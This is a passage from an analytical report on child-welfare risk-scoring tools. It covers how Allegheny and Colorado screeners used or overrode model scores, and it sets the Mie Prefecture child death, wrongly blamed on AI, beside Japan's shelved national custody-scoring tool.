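Staff overrode the tool in about one case in three, though, investigating 66% of the referrals that the screen labelled "mandatory" investigations. Some of these labels were wrong because correct records would have produced a lower score. Staff were more likely to override a wrong label than a right one, but they still investigated 57% of the wrongly labelled referrals.

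Screeners were better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high, so their review protected children from faulty scores much better than it protected families. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and around 30% of the rest. They investigated referrals that belonged in the "mandatory" group at about the same rate whatever score was displayed, even if it was more than 12 points too low. For scores that were too high, the researchers found a clear correction only in the top band.

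The outcomes of the investigations suggest that the screeners' corrections were sound. Investigators do not see the score, but among investigated referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county accepted for services more than half of the families whose scores were understated, compared with 15% of the others.

De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute this result to two conditions. Screeners could still open the underlying records, where the missing history was visible, and they had learned the job before the score was introduced. Staff who joined later might rely on the score more. The "correct" score is also only the model's own prediction, so agreement with it suggests that screeners were reading the records, but not that they knew which children were in danger.

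Even with a score, a family's chance of being investigated depends partly on which worker handles the call. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a 2022 study of the Allegheny tool, reports that senior screeners sent referrals to investigation more often than junior and temporary staff did, even when the referrals had the same characteristics and displayed score.

Overrides also affect the gap between Black and white families. In Allegheny, the gap was smaller in the screeners' decisions than in the tool's flags. For *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng and colleagues (2022) interviewed workers about how they used the scores. According to *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026), workers may regard such tools as flawed and experimental, as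 Cheng and colleagues found, and use their own knowledge to make up for the flaws.

De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that Allegheny staff were more likely to override high scores for white or better-off families. In the "mandatory" group, investigations rose for both Black and white children, slightly more for white children, and the rate did not vary with neighbourhood poverty. By contrast, in a Kentucky study that they cite, judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white defendants, which helped to widen the racial gap in detention.

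### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes in full the randomised trial in Colorado mentioned in the previous section. The county sends most reports to a team of about five social workers, who meet on a weekday morning and must agree on whether to investigate. From November 2020 to March 2022, the researchers randomly assigned each household to one of two groups. For one group, the team could open a score from 1 to 20 after hearing the allegation, while for the other the same screen showed no score. Households that were reported again stayed in the same group.

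The trial covered 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals. Its score, like Allegheny's, predicted removal from home within two years, but the model did not use the current allegation and relied mostly on the household's past contact with child protection. Teams did not have to consult the score, but their notes show that they did in at least 73% of the discussions where it was available.

Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records, which do not depend on the agency's own decisions. They counted six kinds of visit that researchers associate with maltreatment, including injuries, exposure to drugs and emergencies that ordinary care could have prevented. They started counting 30 days after the report to exclude medical care prompted by the investigation.

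Children whose teams had access to the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, or about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. This difference is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). All six measures fell, and an index combining them fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The researchers had registered the six measures in advance but not the index, so the second p-value calls for some caution. Other ways of combining the measures gave similar results, though the weakest had a p-value of 0.10.

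Two further checks support the main finding. For 11% of the children assigned to the score, a temporary fault stopped the team from opening it. Those children did about as well as the control group, as expected if seeing the score helped. Less urgent hospital visits, which have little to do with maltreatment, did not change significantly. The trial found no significant effect on removals or new reports, but it was too small to detect even a large change in removals.

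The effect on disparities is less certain. When workers had no access to the score, girls, Hispanic children and children in families on food stamps had significantly worse results on the hospital index than other children. Black children also had worse results, but the estimate was imprecise. Access to the score narrowed these gaps by an estimated 50% to 80%, but none of the reductions is statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills later traced to an error in how they used their statistics software.

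In the trial, teams that did not see the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-median scores than other children with similar scores. Teams that saw the score investigated both at about the same rate. Only 170 children in the trial were recorded as Black, and some of the groups in this comparison had just over 20 children. The score probably reduced unnecessary investigations of low-risk Black children in this county, but the size of the reduction is very uncertain.

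### Why access helped when teams did not follow the score

Access to scores changed which children teams investigated among those with similar scores. It did not lead teams to investigate more families or make them more likely to investigate children with high scores. With or without access, the chance of an investigation hardly varied with the score.

Grimon and Mills found that children whom teams screened out later did better on the hospital index, by 0.06 standard deviations, when the team had access to the score. The agency had investigated neither group, so teams must have become better at recognising which children were safe to leave alone. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%. These results suggest that the same number of investigations produced fewer missed cases and fewer wrongful flags.

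The researchers think the score helped because it summarised the family's history, which left workers more time to think about the new allegation. Notes from the meetings give this some support. With access to the score, teams were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4.3 points more likely to use words that place events in time, such as "new" or "prior". The benefit came almost entirely from difficult cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

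A high score also does not mean that another investigation would help. Of the children with the highest score, 30% had been investigated in the previous year. Knowing this, a team might reasonably visit a child with a lower score and a worrying new allegation instead. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than that on injuries, and Grimon and Mills cannot rule out that any prompt to think about family history would have worked just as well.

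They also estimated what would have happened if the model had chosen which 30% of children to investigate. Even on assumptions that favoured the model, children would have done no better than they did when teams made the decision after seeing the score. The model would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did without the score.

A second estimate bears on rules like Allegheny's, which makes investigation the default for high scores. When teams could not see the score, the children with a score of 20 whom they screened out later suffered harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average. When teams could see it, the figure was about 0.1. Teams that could see the score were therefore already finding most of the children whom a default rule would have caught.

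These results may not carry over to every agency. The county was 92% white and investigated only 30% of reports, compared with about half nationally. It made decisions through group discussion, whereas in Allegheny a single screener takes the call. Vaithianathan's centre built the tool and supplied the scores. Grimon and Mills work at other universities but describe the trial as part of a wider research programme led by Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein.

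The score had a more direct effect in another trial. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) studied 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors received a score to help them decide which cases needed closer scrutiny. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children with the highest predicted risk, changed little for the others and reduced later reports of maltreatment. The study found no evidence that it widened racial disparities. The fall in reports is encouraging, but children in foster care are no longer in the home that prompted the first report, so reports could have fallen somewhat even if some placements were unnecessary.

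The average effects look small over larger areas. In *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, Eiermann (2024) used data from 121 counties in eight states and found that confirmed maltreatment among investigated children fell by around 1% after agencies adopted models for use during investigations. The fall was concentrated among lower-risk children and among Black and Hispanic children.

### Scores in the morning but not in the afternoon

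*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) examines a risk-scoring tool that an unnamed county in the western United States introduced in December 2021. Because of a technical limit, screening teams could see scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones, and the study uses this difference to estimate the tool's effect. The data consist of about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, each linking one child to one referral. According to the abstract, access to the score reduced investigations of low-risk referrals and moved some of the remaining cases to a less intrusive kind of assessment, but it had no effect on higher-risk referrals, and the effects faded.

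The paper's tables support only part of this. The main regressions use about 22,800 records for whether a score was available and 6,845 for whether a team used it, far fewer than 130,000. The table below adds up the coefficients from the regressions with the most controls to give the estimated change, in percentage points, in the chance that a referral was screened in.

| Predicted risk | Score available | Score used |
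|---|---|---|
| Very low | −3.7 | −1.8 |
| Low | −4.0 | −9.1 |
| Medium | −2.2 | −8.6 |
| High | +4.8 | −4.2 |
| Very high | +1.6 | −1.7 |

Both columns show fewer investigations of lower-risk referrals, although most of these estimates are statistically weak. The columns differ on high-risk referrals. When a score was available, investigations of high-risk referrals rose relative to very-low-risk ones, a statistically significant difference that does not fit the abstract. The second column is harder to interpret because teams chose when to consult the score and may have done so more often for certain kinds of case. Without adjustment, teams investigated 46% of referrals when they used the score and 39% when they did not, the opposite of what the regressions show.

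The claim about less intrusive assessments has less support. In the simplest regressions, 33.1% of referrals went to the informal track when no score was available, compared with 29.7% when one was. Among referrals that teams screened in, the share sent to the informal track fell from about 70% to 68%.

None of the tables breaks the effects down by date, so they do not show whether the effects faded. In their discussion, Haim and Vaithianathan write once that the effects "could be subsiding" and once that they "subsided", even though teams' use of the tool increased over time. Workers may have learned what they could from the scores, or stopped paying attention to them.

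A more basic problem is that the study doesn't measure the gap between morning and afternoon decisions before the tool arrived, so nobody can separate the effect of the scores from ordinary differences between the two sets of meetings. Haim and Vaithianathan describe it as a difference-in-differences study, which would compare that gap before and after the tool arrived. But they also write that such a design was impossible because unreliable timestamps kept them from telling morning and afternoon meetings apart throughout the period. After the tool arrived, morning teams investigated 48% of referrals and afternoon teams 37%, although the average predicted risk was the same. That difference is larger than any effect in the table and runs in the opposite direction to most of them.

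The paper is therefore reasonable evidence that scores did not greatly change decisions in this county, but poor evidence about the direction of any change. It also has no measure of harm from a source outside the agency. Haim, of Tel Aviv University, wrote it with Vaithianathan, who led the team that built Allegheny's model, but they call the tool's effects modest and the results a cautionary tale.

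Another of their analyses is more informative about how a score can influence people. The screen gave each score a colour, from green to red, and a label, from very low to very high. Haim and Vaithianathan compared referrals just below and just above each boundary, which had almost the same predicted risk. Most boundaries made no difference, but teams were more likely to investigate referrals just above the boundary between orange and red, and more likely to choose the formal, more intrusive track for them. The county had not told teams what to do with a red score, so some seem to have treated the colour as a recommendation.

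### What teams said about the scores

Eiermann and colleagues transcribed recordings of 41 team meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, held soon after the county introduced a similar score. The meetings covered 207 reports. The county had randomly chosen which teams could see scores, so only some of the reports had one. Teams spent about 12 minutes on each report, and those with access to scores were told to form their own view before opening the score.

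Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores and mostly ignored those in between. One called a score of 12 "a very neutral number for me", and another found middling scores "useless". The screen also showed what percentage of children with each score later went into care, from under 5% for scores below 9 to 35% for a score of 20, but nobody discussed these percentages. Grimon and Mills also found that teams in their trial talked only about the 1-to-20 number.

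When a score matched the team's view, workers acknowledged it and moved on to the next report. The researchers found no case in which anyone questioned a matching score. When a score did not match, workers looked for reasons the tool was wrong. They suggested that it gave too much weight to old records or to particular factors such as alcohol, or that it had no information about the family's circumstances. In one case of suspected neglect with a score of 19, the team screened the report out after a worker pointed out that the child was not malnourished, had soap to wash with and had made it home from school.

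Some of these reasons were good, since the model did not use the current report. Others rested on misunderstandings, such as expecting a parent's criminal record to raise the score when the model did not include criminal records. The county had given everyone three hours of training, yet some workers said they had not read the materials or did not know which records the model used. A worker who does not know what goes into a score cannot tell whether a surprising one reflects information the team has overlooked.

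A score changed the decision in only two of the reports, and both times it led to more protection. A team that had planned to screen out an allegation of physical abuse reconsidered unexplained cuts after seeing a score of 16. Another team was about to screen out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. After seeing a score of 20, it alerted the colleagues handling that referral. Across all the reports, Eiermann and colleagues found no significant relationship between the score and the decision.

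The study found no organised resistance to the tool, and workers did not treat it as a threat to their authority. But the recordings come from one county in the first months of use, and the workers knew that researchers were watching. The study also did not follow the children, so it cannot show whether the teams or the scores were right when they disagreed. In the larger trial that produced the recordings, teams with access to the tool were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports.

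The order of events may explain why scores seem to have had more effect in Grimon and Mills's trial than in Douglas County. In the trial, teams heard the allegation, saw the score and then discussed what to do. In Douglas County, teams had already reached a view when they saw the score, so it could only confirm or contradict that view. Nobody has tested the two orders against each other.

### When workers must justify an override

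Under Allegheny's rule for high scores, screeners see that the model rates the family as high risk, and they need a supervisor's approval to screen the report out. The rise in investigations from 58% to 71% could come from either the warning or the approval requirement, and De-Arteaga and colleagues could not separate the two effects. In a 2024 research summary, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services writes that supervisors override the tool's defaults "regularly", which fits an override rate of one in three.

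Allegheny's software has a default for low scores as well as high ones, and proposes screening out low-scoring reports in which every child is at least seven. Staff can override either default, but those who are unsure or short of time have a reason to accept it. Accepting the default can let a wrongful flag stand when the score is high, or leave a child in danger when it is low.

Workers can also feel pressure to follow a score when no formal rule requires it. In one of the Douglas County meetings, workers worried that if they screened out a report, a supervisor might reverse the decision "because of the score". They could depart from the score, but they expected to have to defend doing so.

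Haim and Vaithianathan would go further than most agencies have. They suggest that teams might have to investigate every high-risk referral unless they record a reason not to, and they argue that the score predicted removals better than the teams' decisions did. But screening teams have to decide whether the new allegation meets the legal test for an investigation, not predict removals, and Haim and Vaithianathan acknowledge that the model has no information about the allegation. They also rely on group discussion to prevent automation bias, a protection that an agency with a single screener would lack. Some critics want the worker to keep the final say, and Haim and Vaithianathan count Kawakami and colleagues (2022), who studied how child-welfare workers use these tools, among them.

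Requiring workers to give reasons could still be useful if the rule covered both high and low scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people who had to account for their decisions were less prone to automation bias, and other research in which time pressure made it worse. Asking for a short reason whenever a decision departs from an extreme score would make workers think about the disagreement without pushing them towards investigation, and would leave a record for auditors to check.

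### Effects on missed cases and wrongful flags

The invented agency from the first section shows how these responses change the errors. Of the 10,000 reports it receives, 500 concern children who will be seriously harmed. Its model flags 1,000 reports, including 200 of those 500. The agency has enough staff to investigate exactly 1,000 reports. Every investigation of a child who would not have been harmed counts as a wrongful flag, whether the model or a worker chose it.

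| Response | Flagged reports investigated | Other reports investigated | Missed cases | Wrongful flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers follow the score | 1,000 | 0 | 300 | 800 |
| Score influences workers, who judge the allegation well | 600 | 400 | 260 | 760 |
| Score influences workers, who override at random | 600 | 400 | 367 | 867 |
| Workers judge well but must justify screening out a flagged report | 700 | 300 | 270 | 770 |

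If workers always follow the score, the agency makes the same errors as the model, missing every harmed child whose records look unremarkable and investigating every family whose records look bad. None of the studies above found workers doing this consistently, but Allegheny still investigated a large share of the wrongly labelled families.

When workers depart from the model's recommendations, they can reduce both kinds of error or increase both. In the second row, workers clear 400 flagged reports that include 40 harmed children, and use the time to investigate 400 others that include 80 harmed children. In the third row, they swap the same number of reports without any insight and do worse than if they had followed the model. The Colorado trial is the best evidence that real workers can improve on the model, as in the second row.

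The fourth row adds a rule that makes it harder to screen out a flagged report. Workers investigate 100 of the 400 flagged reports they would otherwise have cleared, and find 10 more harmed children. To make room, they drop 100 unflagged reports they would have investigated, and miss 20 harmed children as a result. An agency with staff for 100 extra investigations could keep those reports and would miss 250 children, compared with 260 without the rule, but it would make 90 more wrongful flags. Allegheny's overall investigation rate stayed at about 45% after the tool arrived, which suggests that extra visits to high-scoring families there replaced visits to others. If screeners judge badly, however, the same rule would protect children from their mistakes.

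If workers ignore the score, the agency keeps making whatever errors it made before. Some of these can be serious. In the Colorado control group, screened-out children with the highest score later did much worse than average. Ignoring only the middling scores, as the Douglas County teams did, does less harm but may still miss many children, since almost half of the Allegheny reports that led to a placement fell outside the high-risk group. Workers can also ignore a score by never opening it, as caseworkers did in Mie Prefecture, Japan.

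## Japan: a child's death in Mie Prefecture and a national tool stopped after testing

Japan's prefectures and some of its cities run child guidance centres, which receive reports of suspected abuse. A centre can take a child into temporary custody without the parents' consent, in principle for up to two months. In fiscal 2022 the centres handled 214,843 abuse consultations and took children into custody because of abuse 29,860 times, according to *A look back at media coverage of AI for child abuse assessment* (Kishimoto and Kudo, 2025).

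The two researchers, both at Osaka University, examine two AI systems built to help with custody decisions. Mie Prefecture, in central Japan, has used one since 2020, and a girl known to one of the prefecture's centres died in 2023. The national government developed the other and halted it before release. The national tool did badly in its trial, but in Mie the staff had made their decision before the system produced a result. Newspapers presented both cases as failures of AI.

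### Mie's checklist and the app built on it

In 2012 two infants in Mie, aged five and ten months, died of abuse. Akira Suzuki, who headed one of the prefecture's centres at the time, told METI Journal, the industry ministry's magazine, that relying on experience and instinct would probably lead to similar cases (*Utilizing AI to better protect children, anticipate child abuse risks*, 2019). Kota Takaoka, a clinical psychologist then at Chiba University, worked with the centres' staff on a 15-item checklist. If any item applied, staff had to consider temporary custody. The items included a scar or bruise above the neck or on the abdomen, and losing contact with the parent or the child while the centre was supervising the family.

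The prefecture decided the checklist's purpose before writing it. According to slides by Mie's central child guidance office, a child's safety came before a good relationship with the parents, and staff were to give up the idea that a centre must never be wrong. They could accept taking a child into custody and later learning that it was unnecessary, but not leaving a child to die because nobody was certain. They were also told not to get stuck on whether the parent had caused the injury. This amounts to choosing a low threshold for custody. There were 198 cases of emergency custody for abuse in 2012, and the number had doubled by 2015. Schools and nurseries disliked the change, according to METI Journal.

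Takaoka then moved to the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a public research body, where his team analysed about 6,000 of Mie's cases from 2013 to 2018 and used them to build AiCAN, a tablet app. A worker enters what is known about a new case, and the app compares it with the old ones to estimate the severity of the abuse, the chance that it will recur, the need for custody and the number of days until the centre can close the case. Centres began testing it in July 2019, and all of Mie's centres adopted it a year later. By then Takaoka had founded a company, also called AiCAN, to supply it.

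When the prefecture launched the system, it said the time from receiving a report to finishing the first response and its paperwork had fallen, in the best case, from about 26 hours to about 10. It also said staff could send managers photographs from home visits, write records while travelling, and see which questions would change the risk estimate most. These benefits do not show whether the estimates were accurate.

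The system was also meant to make up for child welfare officers' inexperience. About 40% of Japan's officers had less than three years' experience when the field test began, according to AIST's *Development of Child Abuse Response and Decision Making Support System Employing AI* (2021). In Mie, the share had reached 66% by April 2024, according to Mie Prefecture's *State of the Child Guidance Centres* (2024).

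### The girl in Tsu

Mie Prefecture's review committee on child-abuse deaths (2024) gives the fullest account of the case in its inquiry report, published on 29 March 2024. The girl was born at home in February 2019 to a mother who had seen no doctor during the pregnancy. Eight days later the mother left her at a hospital in Kumamoto that accepts babies from parents who feel unable to keep them. The mother told staff that she wanted to raise the child but could not afford to.

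The girl spent two years in infant homes. Her mother had hidden the birth from her own parents, and the centre required her to tell them before the girl could return, so mother and daughter did not meet for more than 21 months. The girl went home in March 2021. The centre held no handover meeting with the city or the nursery and closed the case that same day, although national guidance recommends staying involved for about six months.

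Warning signs followed within months. In August the mother told a family support centre that she could not feel the girl was her own child. In October, after nobody had seen the girl for more than a month, the nursery persuaded the mother to bring her in. The girl's leg hurt too much for her to stand. Her sister said that a demon had done it, and the mother said the girl had fallen out of bed.

On 8 February 2022 the nursery told the child guidance centre that the girl had bruises on both cheeks and both ears. The girl had said her mother did it. Centre staff went to the home but spoke to the mother first, and only at the front door. They never looked at the bed or the toy box that were said to have caused the injuries. According to Kishimoto and Kudo, they decided against custody because the bruises were too slight to identify as abuse and the mother seemed willing to accept guidance.

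The mother called the centre the next day, and ten days after the report she told staff that the girl might not need her as a mother. The centre planned a home visit, but the mother asked to postpone it. The caseworker changed in the spring, and nobody took up the plan again.

The girl did not attend nursery after 11 July 2022. The nursery asked the centre to visit her in August and again in December. A contractor that gathered information for the centre visited the nursery four times and reported her absences. In January 2023 the mother stopped sending weekly messages about the girl's absence. At the end of that month a nursery worker visited the home and saw the girl playing. The inquiry's chronology lists no later sighting by any professional.

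On 17 May the centre realised from the contractor's report that it had not seen the girl for about ten months. Late on 25 May her mother called an ambulance, and the girl died the next morning, aged four. Police arrested the mother in June on suspicion of causing the death by injury. In its verdict on 8 March 2024, the criminal court found that the abuse had been continuing.

### What the inquiry found

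The committee had five members: a law professor, a lawyer, a child psychiatrist, a supervisor of school social workers and the head of a non-profit that supports mothers. It met 15 times, studied the agencies' records and interviewed their staff. The committee found that staff had hardly used the AI result when they decided against custody. Because of how the centre ran the system, results were normally not available until the next day. Login records showed no sign that the caseworker or their managers had looked at the analysis on the day of the decision. Staff mostly used the tablets to share photographs and notes.

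The company AiCAN responded that its software displays results immediately. Both statements can be true if the delay came from when or how staff entered the information, and the committee blamed how the system was operated. Kishimoto and Kudo interpret the company's reply to mean that the system has since changed.

Staff had also filled in the risk sheet wrongly. They marked items "no" when nobody had checked them, which recorded possible risks as absent. The AI looked for past cases with a similar pattern on this sheet. If these answers fed into the result, the system may have compared the girl with children who had fewer warning signs than she did. The sheet also gave too little explanation of why staff had decided against custody.

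The committee thought that staff had been too ready to see the situation as normal. The mother made a much better impression in person than they had expected from her history, and they trusted that impression too much. The prefecture's policy had tried to prevent this error ten years earlier. Its checklist included bruises above the neck and loss of contact with the family, which happened later. Staff could have seen without a statistical model that the case called for a discussion of custody.

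Other information was available, but nobody put it together. The nursery weighed the girl regularly, and in her first year there she hardly gained any weight, going from somewhat heavy for her age to somewhat thin. A growth chart would have shown this as a sign of possible neglect. The centre checked that her eldest sister was attending school and concluded that the risk was not high, although the girl, unlike her two siblings, had spent her first two years apart from their mother. The contractor's visits had no stated purpose, and nobody had decided which findings should trigger action. The committee thought that if the caseworker had seen the girl in December 2022, the centre might have noticed the neglect.

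### Press reports and the question of blame

In July 2023 The Japan Times reported that the prefecture had decided not to take the girl into custody "based on an artificial intelligence assessment". The system had shown a figure of 39%. Coverage abroad simplified the story. The web address of Aitken's Fox News article describes an AI system that computed the girl was "likely safe".

The order of events contradicts this account. Staff decided against custody first and ran the analysis the next day. The centre did not meet the family again to update the figure, so it stayed unchanged for over a year, until the girl's death. Kishimoto and Kudo write that the AI served as a "scapegoat", which drew attention away from the people who had made the decision.

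The figure meant that the centres had taken the child into custody in 39% of similar past cases. Those decisions depended on policy and resources as well as danger, so the figure did not show that the child was safe. Custody numbers doubled within a few years of Mie introducing its checklist, so the same child could have had a very different figure depending on which years the system learned from. Mie's two custody facilities have 35 places between them, and Takaoka warned in a research report for the health ministry that as demand grew, centres might leave children at home against their own judgement for lack of space. Each such decision would lower the figure for similar children in later cases.

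If the centres had taken 39 of 100 similar children into custody, the system would display 39%, regardless of how many of the other 61 later came to harm. The percentage uses past custody decisions as a proxy for harm, and staff were meant to use it to make new custody decisions.

The app's figure of 39% suggests that staff had taken children like this girl into custody about twice as often as usual. In fiscal 2022, Mie's centres handled 2,408 abuse consultations and took children into custody because of abuse 477 times, or about 20 times per 100 consultations, according to Mie Prefecture's annual report on child protection (2024). The comparison is rough, because the annual figures count some children more than once and the app also draws on older cases. A worker who knew the usual rate might have read 39% as a warning, but one who expected a dangerous case to score above 50% might have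 found it reassuring.

The governor told reporters in July 2023 that the AI's figures were only for reference, that no percentage required custody or ruled it out, and that several people should make the final decision together. The system was designed to be used this way, but a worker who sees a figure of 39% has no indication of what to do with it. The head of the centre testified that the figure had matched the specialists' own impression of the case in February 2022. If so, seeing it in time would probably have confirmed their decision.

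If the press account were right, the fault would lie with the system, the officials who bought it and the staff who deferred to it, and withdrawing the system would be an obvious remedy. The inquiry instead held the organisations responsible. It found that the centre did not check on the child, that the city left the case to the centre when it should have coordinated the agencies, and that new caseworkers had too little training and support. The committee wrote that its purpose was to prevent further deaths, not to pursue individuals, and its report names no member of staff.

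The inquiry's account is much better supported, since it rests on login records, case files and interviews. But its login finding covers only the day of the decision. The 39% figure was on file for the next 15 months, and the report doesn't discuss whether it made anyone less worried as the girl's absences mounted.

The committee also recommended improving the app, collecting more data and training staff to use it more. Such training is worthwhile only if the app is informative, and the committee gave no evidence that wider use would have helped this girl. Kishimoto and Kudo point out that the committee appears to have had no AI specialist among its members.

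### What Mie changed

From August 2023 Mie required centres and their partner agencies to see children in person when checking on them. Where staff had been checking every three months on children who did not attend nursery or school, they had to start checking monthly. Staff must now also repeat the risk assessment when a family's circumstances change or a child is absent without a clear reason. Before the girl's death they assessed risk only when deciding on an emergency visit or custody, so her absence from nursery did not prompt a new assessment.

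These rules directly address what went wrong. Another new rule, that staff must check the AI's risk evaluation, addresses a lapse that the inquiry found but did not show to have affected the outcome. Mie Prefecture still ran the system at all its centres in September 2024 and planned to use it to make risk assessments more accurate.

### A national tool for the custody decision

After a girl died of abuse in Tokyo's Meguro ward in 2018, the government promised a series of reforms. In March 2019 ministers agreed to speed up work on an AI tool for judging how urgent a case was. AiCAN surveyed the country's centres for the health ministry in fiscal 2020 and drafted an outline specification. Its report found that about half of the centres' staff had less than three years' experience, and that busier centres tended to have more inexperienced staff.

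More than nine in ten of the centres that replied to the survey did not analyse their own case data, according to Kishimoto and Kudo. Almost all used risk sheets, but only about a tenth of them did anything to keep staff from scoring the same situation differently. The two researchers question whether the government should have put AI ahead of basic record-keeping.

In *Use of AI in Child Abuse Cases* (2022), the health ministry expected the tool to help inexperienced staff in particular and to speed up custody decisions. After interviewing Mie and other local governments, the ministry also listed as a known problem that the AI's judgement differed from the instincts of veteran staff. This difference was later the reason for stopping the tool.

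The new Children and Families Agency took over the project, and developers had nearly finished a prototype by March 2024. The project cost about 1 billion yen from fiscal 2021 onwards. The developers trained the model on roughly 5,000 abuse records. A worker answered 91 questions about a case, such as whether the child had injuries and how the parents behaved, and the tool returned scores from 0 to 100, including scores for the need for custody and the risk of recurrence. It also listed the five answers that most affected each score.

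The national tool was separate from Mie's system. After newspapers reported in March 2025 that the government had shelved the tool, AiCAN announced that it had no involvement in it. The company had worked only on the early survey and outline.

### The trial on 100 past cases

The agency had the prototype tested before deciding whether to release it. Nomura Research Institute's *Survey on the Use of Digital Technology in Child Guidance Centres' Work* (2025) describes the trial, which ran from September to October 2024. Centres run by ten local governments supplied 100 past cases. Staff at each centre re-enacted an emergency meeting, entered what had been known at the time of the original decision, and compared the tool's scores with the views of senior staff who regularly decide on custody.

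| Senior staff's view of the score | Custody score | Recurrence score |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | 37 | 49 |
| Too low | 41 | 36 |
| Too high | 13 | 7 |
| Range too wide to be useful | 8 | 3 |
| Could not say | 1 | 5 |

Press reports gave 62 errors: 41 custody scores that were too low, 13 that were too high and 8 that covered too wide a range. The institute uses 63 in its conclusions because it includes one case that staff could not judge. Scores were too low about three times as often as they were too high.

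The tool was also most convincing in cases where staff least needed help. More than half of the 37 reasonable custody scores were high ones, in cases with severe abuse, a child who refused to go home or a parent with no wish to change. When workers had little information and might have welcomed advice, the tool had few answers to calculate from and tended to return a range too wide to act on.

Sakamaki (2025), in *Japan postpones deploying AI tool to detect child abuse amid high error rates*, wrote that the tool was "incorrect in about 60 percent of cases". The trial does not establish this, because it measured how often the score disagreed with senior staff, who can be wrong, as the Mie case shows. The centres also described what happened to each child afterwards, but the published results do not compare the scores with those outcomes, so the 41 low scores cannot be counted as missed cases.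 Staff may also have judged the scores with the benefit of hindsight.

The centres also chose the cases to cover different kinds of abuse, family circumstances and custody decisions, rather than at random, so the error rate for ordinary reports could be higher or lower. Even so, a gap of this size is a strong reason not to use the tool. Staff pointed to particular facts that the tool had missed, and a tool meant to support workers can't do much good if experienced ones see such omissions in case after case.

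### Why the scores were too low

The main fault was in the questions, which left out some important facts. The tool had nowhere to record that a child was afraid of a parent, that a child was too delayed in development to ask for help, or that a mother had given birth in a toilet without knowing she was pregnant. It counted weight loss only when the child had fallen far below the normal range for their age. The girl in Tsu had lost weight without becoming that thin, so the tool could have missed this sign, as her nursery and the centre did.

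Other questions recorded that something had happened but not how bad it was. A light scratch received the same answer as a set of old and new bruises, and one minor report years ago received the same answer as a series of increasingly serious ones. The tool also could not distinguish a child who was reluctant to go home from one who was terrified of it. Munro's example of the yes/no box for drug use illustrates the same problem.

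The tool also scored some children too high because its questions were mostly about danger. Senior staff took into account things that lower the risk, such as a grandparent who could take the child in or a school that saw the child every day, but the tool could not.

Outside experts told the press that 5,000 records were too few. Nomura Research Institute doubted that more records or a better algorithm would make the tool accurate enough, because the records would still lack the same facts. More questions might have helped, but staff already had to agree on almost 100 answers in a meeting about a child who might be in immediate danger. They found the work manageable in most cases but too slow in the most urgent ones.

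Staff also worried that a low score would give junior colleagues a wrong first impression of a case. Several said that a junior worker should use the tool only with an experienced one. This restriction removed much of the tool's purpose, since the government had wanted it largely because experienced workers were scarce. Allegheny's experience gives the worry some support, because the screeners there who caught scores that were too low had learned the job before the score existed.

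### Postponed, but in a different form

Nomura Research Institute set three conditions for a national release. The scores had to be reasonably accurate, the tool had to avoid giving any high-risk child a low score, and staff had to be able to use it in the time available. The prototype met only the third condition, with reservations.

No model could meet the second condition if it were taken literally, and neither could the staff the model was meant to help. The institute said it was this strict because centres across the country would use the same tool in different ways, so the designers could not count on local staff to catch its mistakes. The strictness did not affect the outcome, because the prototype would have failed a far more lenient test.

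In December 2024 the agency announced that it was postponing the release because centres were unlikely to use the tool and it could lead them to wrong decisions. Two months later the Yomiuri newspaper reported that the agency had shelved it. Unseen Japan's *Japan Cancels Billion-Yen AI Child Abuse Detection System After Failed Tests* then wrongly reported that the project was over and that all 62 disputed scores had been too low. The blog also repeats a case from the Yomiuri in which a child described their mother beating their head on the floor and was given a score of 2 to 3 out of 100.

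The project is postponed, but the agency and its advisers have abandoned the prototype's long questionnaire. They now hope for a tool that learns from written case notes, which can describe how severe an injury was or how a child behaved. Centres would first have to write those notes more uniformly.

Kishimoto and Kudo argue that public bodies should decide before a project starts what result would make them stop, because officials find it hard to end something they have begun. In this case the three conditions appeared only after most of the money had been spent. But the agency tested the tool before releasing it and acted on the result. No child came to harm because of the tool. Mie's system, by contrast, had been in daily use for three years before its workings came under public scrutiny.

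### From scoring children to writing up interviews

The government moved its money to a less risky use of AI. The supplementary budget for fiscal 2024 funded a national tool to transcribe and summarise interviews and phone calls. An earlier time study found that caseworkers in eight groups spent between 31% and 60% of their time on enquiries and paperwork, and only 8% to 18% on interviews and home visits. Each group had only three to twelve workers, but the difference was large in all of them. If the tool saves time, workers could see more children. It can also make mistakes, such as leaving a child's remark out of a summary, and those would enter the record that later decisions depend on.

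Nomura Research Institute also sketched tools for the next five years or so. One would read case notes and warn a supervisor when staff had not seen a child for more than three months. This alert involves no prediction and needs little more than reliable dates. It would have addressed the failure that mattered most in the Mie case, where the centre took about ten months to notice that it had lost sight of the girl. Records are again the obstacle, because some centres keep them in word-processor files with no separate field for the date of a visit.

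Hiroshima Prefecture is testing a separate model on municipal records such as missed health checks and school absences, and has found that the model gives low risk scores to some children who already receive support.

As part of the national project, the Children and Families Agency invited bids on 22 January 2026 to set up standard AI tools for child guidance centres nationwide and a new version of the system that agencies use to share information about children in need of protection (*Japanese Government Procurement*, 2026). The contract runs to 31 March 2027. The notice does not specify what the AI tools will do, so it is unclear whether they will include a risk score.

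## Illinois and England: models that missed children at risk

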